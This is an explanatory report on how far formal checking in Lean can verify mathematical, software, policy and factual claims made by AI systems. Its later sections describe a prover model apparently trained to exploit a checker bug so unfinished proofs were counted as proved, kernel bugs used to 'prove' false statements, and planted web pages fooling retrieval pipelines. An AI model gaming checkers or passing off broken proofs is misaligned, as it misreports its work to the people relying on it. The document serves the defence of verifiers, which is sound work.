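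The label "correct" is right for the theorem but would be wrong for the written proof, which Lean never checked. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found the same behaviour on a larger scale. They made 2,637 small edits to problems and their solutions, changing a number or symbol or removing the reason for a step. For example, if a solution moved from 2*x* + 3 = 17 to 2*x* = 14, an edit might replace 14 with 16. A faithful translator should carry the 16 into Lean, where the proof would fail, but the seven models they tested often restored the original.

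This is because such systems usually revise their Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the Lean proof has to depart from it to be accepted.

The most prominent case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A Millennium Prize problem asks whether smooth solutions can break down. OpenAI announced a proof on September 8, 2026 and wrote its results out in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems about breakdown. The first is that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever with bounded energy. The second is similar but covers flows that are periodic in space.

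The Lean code proves these theorems, but Bastounis and colleagues found that it doesn't always match the accompanying paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, *F*. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from how each argument adds up the waves that make up *F*. With four extra derivatives, the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* shrinks like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. In two dimensions such sums are finite whenever the power is above 2, so the paper's sharper bound also seems sound. But the Lean code does not prove it, and the final theorem evidently doesn't depend on it.

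The other, larger mismatch is in a bound used in proving that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's written proof is right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong. Labeling the lemmas in the paper would require a faithful formal statement and a proof of each one. Finding mismatches may be getting easier. When the researchers pointed Astra to the lemma and to the later bound, it described each discrepancy in under four minutes.

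A theorem can also match the official problem without resolving the problem people had in mind. OpenAI's theorems allow an outside force, as the official problem does. Howlett reported in *Scientific American* (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*) that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Comparing the Lean statement with the official wording would not settle such a dispute.

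### Can ambiguity be resolved automatically?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. Their example is a definition that may not define anything. A textbook author picks a polynomial *p* from a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

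The algebra is trivial if *N* exists, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *N* and *r* refer to nothing. In that case, Bastounis and colleagues think the remark has no faithful translation and a trustworthy system should refuse to translate it.

Determining whether *N* exists takes two unlimited searches, one inside the other. For a single *n*, showing that the equation has no solution means ruling out infinitely many possibilities. This is about as hard as the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a given program eventually stops. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could determine whether the equation has a solution for each *n*. But if *N* doesn't exist, someone using the device could check larger and larger values of *n* forever without learning that.

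Bastounis and colleagues prove that when *k* is at least 9, no procedure can decide every case correctly, even with such a device. Definitions with more layers of "there is" and "for all" are harder still, with no upper limit. The researchers summarise this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that needs only a fixed number of such layers.

This worst-case result rules out a system that handles every definition in an infinite family, but it doesn't show how often hard definitions appear in real mathematics. An author who defines the smallest number with some property normally gives a reason to think one exists, and a translator can check that reason without solving the general problem. The theorem also concerns a system that must always translate correctly or correctly refuse. A system that can return "undecided" could avoid mistakes,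 but it would leave some definitions untranslated. It could also add "if *N* exists" as an explicit condition, which makes the statement easy to prove and lets the reader see what remains uncertain.

The example is more useful as a warning about Lean's default values. A translator might define *N* with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* has a solution for every *n*, so *N* doesn't exist, but Lean sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1 and accepts the proof.

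Ordinary ambiguity usually comes from missing context. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), Feng, Mao and colleagues discuss a ProofNet exercise about a vector space *V*. Earlier in the textbook, the author explains that the scalars may be real or complex. ProofNet's official Lean version covers only complex scalars, a mistake that experts found in a later review. A person or model that saw only the exercise could not have known which scalars the author meant.

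Feng and colleagues tested whether models recognise this situation. They removed the surrounding text from 146 pairs of statements and translations, after which 85 of the pairs had reasonable readings that led to different verdicts. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of those 85 pairs as undecidable. A human reader who knows the textbook could resolve most such cases quickly, so a labelling system should probably give its translator the surrounding pages as well as the claim.

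### Partial remedies

If two AI systems translate the same claim into Lean, a program can use Lean to try to prove that each translation implies the other. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed as faithful and paired each with accepted translations of the same claim by other versions of their agent, which produced 183 pairs. The program proved 113 of them equivalent, including 67 pairs that were written differently. It ran out of time or attempts on the other 70, which may or may not be equivalent.

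An equivalence proof is informative only if it uses the statement it starts from. In Lean, any two theorems that have proofs imply each other, so "2 + 2 = 4" is technically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because someone can prove each one separately and ignore the other. Zhang and colleagues' program therefore checks that each proof uses its starting statement. Even then, equivalence shows only that two translations are both right or both wrong. Two systems that both fail to exclude zero may produce equivalent but wrong statements, so it matters that an expert had confirmed one member of each pair.

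In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a single translation by its consequences. A language model lists statements that should or should not follow from the original claim, another step translates them into Lean, and a program checks which of them follow from the candidate translation. Testing whether the bad version of Fermat's Last Theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³ would reveal the error, since the real theorem covers only positive numbers and does not imply this.

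On 2,183 pairs of claims and translations, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model judge detected 63.3% of the unfaithful translations. The method depends on a model to choose the test statements and translate them faithfully. It also relies on a 30-second limit for each proof attempt, because any translation implies every statement that Lean can prove on its own. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that it can't detect some differences in notation that don't affect what is provable.

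Asking a judge about specific types of error gives a reviewer more information than a score out of 10. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models separately about six types, such as missing conditions and wrong number systems, on 92 problems chosen because they already had labels from earlier reviews or corrections. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The models were better at spotting missing or extra conditions than changes to a formula's logic. Their reports are reliable enough to decide which translations a person should read first, but not to reject translations automatically.

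Feng and colleagues go further and ask models to match each phrase of the original with the corresponding Lean code, and to mark each match as faithful or not. Four specialists spent about eight person-months preparing 460 examples with 4,982 such matches. GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations. For translations with two or more defects, the figure was only 4.5%. A translation would often still be unfaithful after someone repaired every defect Astra reported.

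## Which claims formal checking has covered in practice

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. The release gives some idea of how much formal checking covers when the claims come from a model's own research rather than a benchmark.

### OpenAI's October release

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers address 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model, and puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

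OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Another 14 proofs needed repairs within four days. Lean's kernel would reject a proof broken by a sign error, but three retractions are too few to show how much more reliable the papers with Lean code are.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that the code stated these results. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

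One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Proving a corollary doesn't usually prove the theorem it follows from, so the Lean code supports the label "correct" for Corollary 5.4 but doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. A program that gave each paper a single label would get this wrong.

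Even when the code states the main theorem, someone has to check that it matches the paper's version. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had done the necessary checks, though he had no reason to expect failures. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that many of the papers and their Lean versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Some of this divergence presumably comes from the incomplete formalizations that Buzzard counted.

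Some formal statements are easy to compare with the theorems they express. One of OpenAI's papers proves, in 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a mathematician who knows Lean could probably check that it matches the paper's claim in a few minutes.

### The cost of large formalizations

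Before AI systems could write Lean, formalizing a difficult proof took years. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, writes that more than 20 people spent ten years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem Peter Scholze proposed for formalization, ran from December 2020 to July 2022.

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes formalizing several research results in one or two days each, using AI agents on $200 subscriptions. One agent directs up to 12 others. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest. The agents write the most important statements first and then freeze them, so no agent can make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement.

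Companies have taken on much larger proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, generating about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof many mathematicians consider the longest people have ever written.

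| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A 145-page paper on diffusion (Armstrong) | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow (Armstrong) | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Proofs of this size take substantial resources to check as well as to write. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

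The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes almost no effort to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Claude wrote all the other new Lean code. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version.

The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To know what the Lean version means, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

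Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition meant to describe one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If the definition of one sporadic group also fitted many other groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and easier to prove.

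Axiom also found 34 places where its proof had to depart noticeably from the published record, along with many smaller errors such as misprints. The label "correct" therefore applies to the theorem but not to all of the published arguments for it.

Large libraries may extend formal checking to new subjects. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that algebraic geometry was hard to formalize because a modern proof may rely on a long chain of results that Lean didn't have. The company has translated the subject's standard 7,500-page online reference into 16 million lines of Lean. If the translation is faithful, many more claims in the subject can be stated and proved in Lean. Readers found fatal errors in Meta's translated textbooks, which is a good reason to check Axiom's definitions before relying on them.

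Avigad and colleagues doubt that much of this AI-written code will have lasting value. A team formalizing the best packing of spheres in eight dimensions found it easier to discard an AI-generated proof than to clean it up. This matters little for labelling a single claim, because nobody needs to read a proof once the kernel has accepted it. Definitions matter more, because later claims may depend on them.

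### Where provers still fail

Announcements of large formalizations mostly describe successes. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) also measured failures. It uses 341 theorems with challenging proofs from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses, and avoids results that Mathlib already covers. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the formal statements, so the test measures proving, not translation. Nine AI models each had to write the proofs and any missing definitions and lemmas, with a limit of $200 per theorem. Comparator and a second kernel checked the results.

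GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the theorems (82%). The other eight models together added only one more, which left 59 that no model proved. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5, the second-best model, on some of the sources.

| Subject | Theorems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Submodular functions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 28 |
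| Tensor categories | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| Lie groups and algebras | 28 | 18 | 11 |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the field matters less than how much supporting theory a model has to build. In Astra's successful proofs, 94% of the code that the results depended on was supporting material. The table doesn't estimate what share of all claims in a subject Lean can settle, because the researchers picked theorems beyond Mathlib's coverage.

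In 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs, the model stopped before using up its budget, so some of these theorems might be within reach of a system that keeps trying for longer. All the runs cost about $125,600, and 62% of that went to failed runs. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, proved 180 theorems for about $4,000 in total, or $22 per proof including the cost of its failures.

Feedback from Lean made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 163 of the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill when it could test its work in Lean and search Mathlib, but only 6 when it had one attempt and no tools. Having the textbook's proof made little difference, as Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, proved 204 of the 341 theorems with the textbook and 200 without it. A claim in a model's output may therefore be provable even if the model's argument for it is poor.

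Arnal and colleagues also report a misprint in one of their sources, where a formula for the smallest value of a function *F* on the subsets of a set was missing two factors of ½. For a set with one member, where *F* is 0 on the empty set and −2 on the whole set, the printed formula gives −4, but the smallest value is −2. They corrected the formula before asking for a proof, so a "correct" label from the benchmark applies to the corrected formula, not the printed one.

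### What only an author can decide

Some errors in a paper have an uncontroversial fix, such as restoring a missing factor, but others can be fixed in several ways. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that reviews a research paper, proposes repairs and translates the result into Lean. It prompts the author for a decision whenever a statement is ambiguous or a repair would substantially change a main result.

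The developers of a tool that proves published results in Lean tried it on three of their own papers. The tool proved all 12 results in one paper as printed. Five of the seven results in another paper needed revision, as did 15 of the 29 in the third. Two of those 29 were false and had no repair that kept the original claim. Three papers by the tool's developers can't show how common such errors are, but they show that published mathematics may need repair before Lean can prove it.

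One of the faulty results gave a formula for the effect of a treatment when unobserved random influences on the outcome are extreme. The system found a counterexample in which half the people receive the treatment. Under extreme conditions, it has a large effect on them but would have had almost none on the others. The formula did not account for this difference, so it gave an effect of 3/2 when the true average was 3/4.

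The authors kept the formula and added conditions that rule out this situation, though they could have looked for a different formula that needed fewer conditions. Lean could check either theorem but couldn't determine which one the paper should contain. The system also recorded 94 places where it had to make an interpretation explicit, and it left some questions to the authors, such as whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size.

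A program that labels a model's claims usually has no human author to consult. It could prompt the model to clarify a claim, but the model might choose whichever reading makes the claim true. It is safer to label the original claim incorrect and label the repaired version separately. Even systems that formalize whole papers depend on people. *Paper2Lean* (2026) covers 20 optimization papers, and its developers corrected the Lean code by hand before releasing it.

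### Programs and their specifications

Lean can also check claims about software. A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program should do, and a proof can show that the program meets it for every possible input, while ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that manages bank accounts. One specification requires that a newly created account have a balance of zero. A program that also emptied every other account would satisfy this specification. Another specification would have to forbid that, and if nobody thought to write it, a proof would not reveal the omission.

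Ye and colleagues prepared 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications and asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent met every specification in 27 of the projects. On ten projects, no agent succeeded, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

Thirteen of the projects came from software that already had formal specifications. The other 30 came from Python programs. For these, an AI system drafted specifications from the documentation and tests, and people reviewed them. The reviewers missed some errors, several of which the researchers found by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the supplied code violated it.

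This kind of audit can't detect a specification that is too weak, because code can easily satisfy it. Agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications and was easier to verify. This is sensible, but if the original algorithm was chosen for speed and no specification covered speed, the proof would not show that the code had become slower.

### Rules and policies

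Written rules can sometimes be turned into logic too. Suppose a company allows parental leave for employees who work full time and have been there for at least 12 months, and for nobody else. A chatbot tells a full-time employee, "You can take parental leave." A language model translates the policy, the employee's details and the chatbot's answer into logical formulas. A *solver*, a program that looks for ways to make a set of formulas true, then tests whether the answer is compatible with the policy and the details, and separately whether its opposite is.

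| Time at the company | Could the answer be true? | Could it be false? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Yes | No | Correct |
| 8 months | No | Yes | Incorrect |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

If the answer could be neither true nor false, the policy contradicts itself or the employee's details, and the program should not return a label.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service uses formal checking to test a model's answers against an organisation's documents. The solvers behind such checks have long been in use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that one common type, the SMT solver, accepts only a simple logical language but is predictable enough to run a billion times a day in the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage service.

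That record provides little evidence of how well a language model translates a policy. The access rules for S3 are already in a machine-readable language, whereas a leave policy may contain phrases such as "reasonable notice" or "immediate family". Someone has to decide whether three days is reasonable notice before the solver can apply the rule, and if a language model decides, it is acting as a learned judge. An accuracy figure for a policy checker is therefore informative only if people compared its labels with the original policy, not just with the formulas.

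### Claims with no formal statement to prove

Definitions and rules determine what is true in mathematics, in programs and, to some extent, in company policies. Most other claims can't be settled this way. Benjamin Friedman draws on Descartes to explain the difference in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). People learn about the world through their senses, which can mislead them, whereas mathematicians study abstract objects and can demand much more certainty.

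Lean can express the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, using a list of countries and a number for each country's ambulance fee. But the fee doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics, so the user would have to copy it from a web page and add it as a new axiom. The proof would then only repeat the web page, and Lean can't check whether the page is right, which is the only thing in doubt.

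Historical claims have the same problem. A local history might give 1871 as the year a lighthouse opened, but the book could be wrong, so the date doesn't follow logically from it. Historians judge which records to trust, and a formal proof of the date would have to include that judgement as an assumption.

Claims about value also use terms that have no agreed definition. To formalize "it is the prettiest lighthouse on the coast", someone would first have to define "prettiest", perhaps as winning the most votes in a survey. The new claim could be checked, but it would be about the survey, and a person who disagreed with the original opinion would have no reason to change their mind.

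Many claims combine something provable with something that needs evidence. If a model writes that a town grew by 12%, from 50,000 people to 56,000, a program can confirm the percentage, but the two population figures have to come from documents. Similarly, Lean can prove that a formula gives the right effect for a medical treatment under certain conditions, but a hospital that wants to use the formula still needs evidence that its patients meet those conditions.

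## False claims that verifiers have accepted

Most of the wrong labels described so far came from honest mistakes, such as a bad translation or a misread web page. A verifier can also accept a false claim because a person, or a model in training, has found a weakness in the verifier. Lean's developers publish details of such weaknesses, so Lean's record is fairly easy to examine.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

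In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of models that write Lean proofs. DeepSeek trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof that passed its checks and 0 for each that didn't (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and the smaller one solved 13 that the larger had missed. The paper presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered in training, and noted that the model often took an unusual detour through Mathlib's theory of infinite sizes.

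The detour was part of an exploit. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat, a reader noticed that the paper's two example proofs proved almost nothing. Both used a tactic that searches for a helpful theorem and, if it can't finish the proof, leaves the placeholder `sorry` in the gap. Lean should then give a warning. In the old version that DeepSeek used, the detour caused an error that stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel, and the failed search suppressed both the error and the warning. DeepSeek's checking program apparently relied on these messages, so it counted the theorem as proved.

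In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counts at least three bad proofs that a verifier accepted, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. The other 438 proofs that DeepSeek released for miniF2F passed a check of their axioms. The bad miniF2F proof was in the validation set, so it didn't affect the published test score of 88.9%.

The small model's PutnamBench results are more doubtful. It solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly and only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved its scores on miniF2F and ProofNet. One would expect this if some of the 23 weren't real proofs.

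Listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Running lean4checker alone would have missed it, since lean4checker rechecks stored theorems and this one was never stored. A program for grading students' Lean homework caught the fault by looking for the required theorem in the submission. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the fault among those that comparator doesn't address, which seems too pessimistic because comparator also requires the solution to contain the theorem.

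While investigating, members of the Lean community found a different bug in a newer version. Lean's list of axioms wrongly showed that a theorem whose proof had a gap depended on no axioms, but Lean gave an error when it built the file. Each of these simple checks therefore caught a fault that the other missed.

Nobody has shown exactly how the small model learned the trick. One participant in the discussion first thought it was a coincidence, but changed his mind after testing the proofs. In any case, the model earned the same reward for getting past the checks as for proving a theorem. GasStationManager (2025) points out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that such training encourages a model to break the checker, and that its developers aren't alerted when it succeeds.

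### The kernel bugs of 2026

The kernel made no mistake in the DeepSeek case, because the proofs never reached it. In 2026, people began using AI systems to look for mistakes in the kernels themselves. In a March experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for contradictions in proof assistants. It found seven in the proof assistant Rocq and two in an independent Lean checker, but none in Lean's official kernel.

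According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in the official kernel after its earlier clean result. The bug let a malicious program prove any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were safe.

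The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. A labelling program that relied on those two kernels would have labelled the conjecture false, although it is still open.

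According to the developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. When the official kernel processed certain complicated type definitions, it dropped some parts without checking them, so those parts could contain a malformed expression. The old nanoda checked those parts but failed to check a name in one kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression of that kind in a part that the official kernel dropped.

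Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug in the official kernel on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week by then, and nanoda's developer had already fixed it, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean would also have rejected the proof if it had been submitted the usual way, because Lean checks these definitions before passing them to the kernel. Kumar's proof bypassed that check by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

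Apart from the two July bugs, Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, from August 10, list fixes for three definite soundness bugs, meaning bugs that let Lean prove something false. A proof that exploited one of these three bugs could pass comparator if the user ran no independent kernel.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 describe them:

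- The kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal could give different answers depending on which pairs it had compared earlier.
- When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped a safeguard.
- A counter that Lean uses to manage memory could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Exploiting this took a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

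Another fault that month was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used this mismatch, together with native evaluation, to produce a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed blue check marks for the proof, but its list of axioms included one from the compiler.

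| Fault | Fix | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious program in the kernel's process | Version 4.32.1, July 22 | Comparator |
| Unchecked part of a type definition (Collatz) | One hour after the report | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Inconsistent equality test | Version 4.34.0, September 14 | nanoda |
| Mistake about what is a proposition | Version 4.34.0, September 14 | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
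| Memory counter overflow | Version 4.34.0, September 14 | A kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
| Mismatch in compiled code | Three hours for the memory fault, five days for the rest | The list of axioms |

The kernel bugs in the table all require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger one. We can't assume the same of a model that submits proofs to a labelling system. A failed search for bugs also seems to lose its value as evidence quickly. Opus 4.6 found no bugs in the official kernel in March, but people using newer models found several there within six months.

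### Whether two kernels are safer than one

A June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and argues that comparing their results reveals bugs that a single kernel would miss. The argument is strong for accidental errors. If each of two kernels accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one bad proof in a million.

A second kernel protects less against an attacker than against bad proofs submitted at random, because an attacker who can run both kernels can look for a bug in each and then combine them. If each bug takes a week to find, fooling both kernels takes about two weeks, plus the time needed to fit the bugs into one proof.

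The Collatz proof shows that such a combination is possible. It may also show the danger of using an out-of-date checker, since a public bug report gives an attacker half of what they need. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 therefore advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

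Kernels can also share a bug, so an attacker who finds one bug may be able to get a false proof past several kernels. The lean4lean kernel had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its developers copied the official kernel's approach to those definitions. The nanoda kernel has separate code but still accepted the proof that exploited the mistake about propositions.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each kernel has a 30% chance of containing a usable bug of its own, and there is also a 10% chance of a bug that every kernel shares. The chance that an attacker can fool all the kernels is then:

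- One kernel: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%.
- Two kernels: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3² = 18%.
- Three kernels: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ = 12%.

Adding more kernels of this kind can never bring the figure below 10%.

Checking proofs with up-to-date copies of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean would probably have caught any proof that exploited only one of the kernel bugs in the table. In late July, however, the official kernel and lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, and the official kernel and nanoda probably already shared the mistake about propositions. An attacker who knew about both might have combined them in a proof that passed all three kernels, though nobody has shown that this was possible.

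Two kernels are therefore safer than one, but by much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. The gain is greatest when different people write them in different languages from different designs. A kernel that has been proved correct, such as con-leche, is harder to exploit, but the proof doesn't cover faults in the software the kernel depends on, such as the memory bug.

### Testing and rechecking

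Switching to another proof assistant wouldn't avoid the problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz incident, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers. They also made the kernel check some of the definitions it generates, which could stop bugs that nobody has found yet.

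People who train provers disagree about how strictly to check proofs during training. Rute suggests a fast check for rewards and a stricter one at intervals and for all published results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues want to use the strictest check for rewards. This takes more computing time, but if strict checks are only occasional, the model may spend weeks learning an exploit before one finds it.

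GasStationManager proposes adding theorems known to be false to the training problems. If the checker accepts a "proof" of one, the checker must have a bug. Rute doubts that a model would try hard to prove something blatantly false, so the false theorems would have to look plausible. GasStationManager also worries that developers who discard every model caught this way could end up with one that has learned to avoid the false theorems.

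A language model can also check a proof for cheating. GasStationManager showed the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the line with the gap. But they also rejected a Lean-accepted proof of another problem because they couldn't follow its tactics. A language model could flag suspicious proofs for a closer look, but letting it overrule the kernel would discard many correct labels.

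In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, co-authors Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to see through. Max is betting that this will happen, because he expects training against Lean to produce models that cheat. Thomas, who develops tools for Lean, is betting against it. He also expects cheating but thinks experts will spot it quickly, since they can examine the data that comparator exports without running the attacker's code. For example, Lean rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof when someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean.

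Reviewers of the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it relied on an exploit. Thomas concedes that a small exploit in an enormous proof would be much harder to find, and AI systems now produce proofs with millions of lines.

Once developers have fixed a kernel bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover. None contained a `sorry`. All the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs used only the three standard axioms. The other 11 Kimina proofs relied on native evaluation.

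This audit used the version of Mathlib each prover had been built for, which normally means an old version of Lean too. It could find hidden gaps and extra axioms, but probably not a proof that exploits a kernel bug discovered later. Moving old code to a newer version creates false alarms. When a member of the Lean community tried DeepSeek's proofs on Lean 4.19, 73 failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed the theorems they used. Saving proofs in comparator's export format should avoid this, because the exported file includes the definitions each proof needs.

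Rechecking is also possible only if someone kept the proofs. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### Planted and copied evidence

A retrieval pipeline can accept a false claim without a bug. If someone publishes a page with the wrong opening date for a lighthouse, a pipeline may find the page, read it accurately and label the wrong date true. An attacker needs to get false pages into the few search results that the pipeline reads. SAGE, for example, reads at most three per search.

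Copied pages cause a similar problem even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each website is right about such claims 80% of the time. If three websites independently support the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 80%. A pipeline that counts pages finds three supporting pages in both cases, and it would find the same number if one attacker had written all three, which would then provide no evidence.

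Several web pages can repeat an error from one source, just as several kernels can share a bug. The shared source is harder to detect because the pages may not name it, whereas anyone can compare the kernels' public code. Pages written by AI make this worse. A model that invents an opening date could also have written a travel guide containing that date, and a pipeline that finds the guide would treat the model's own mistake as outside evidence.

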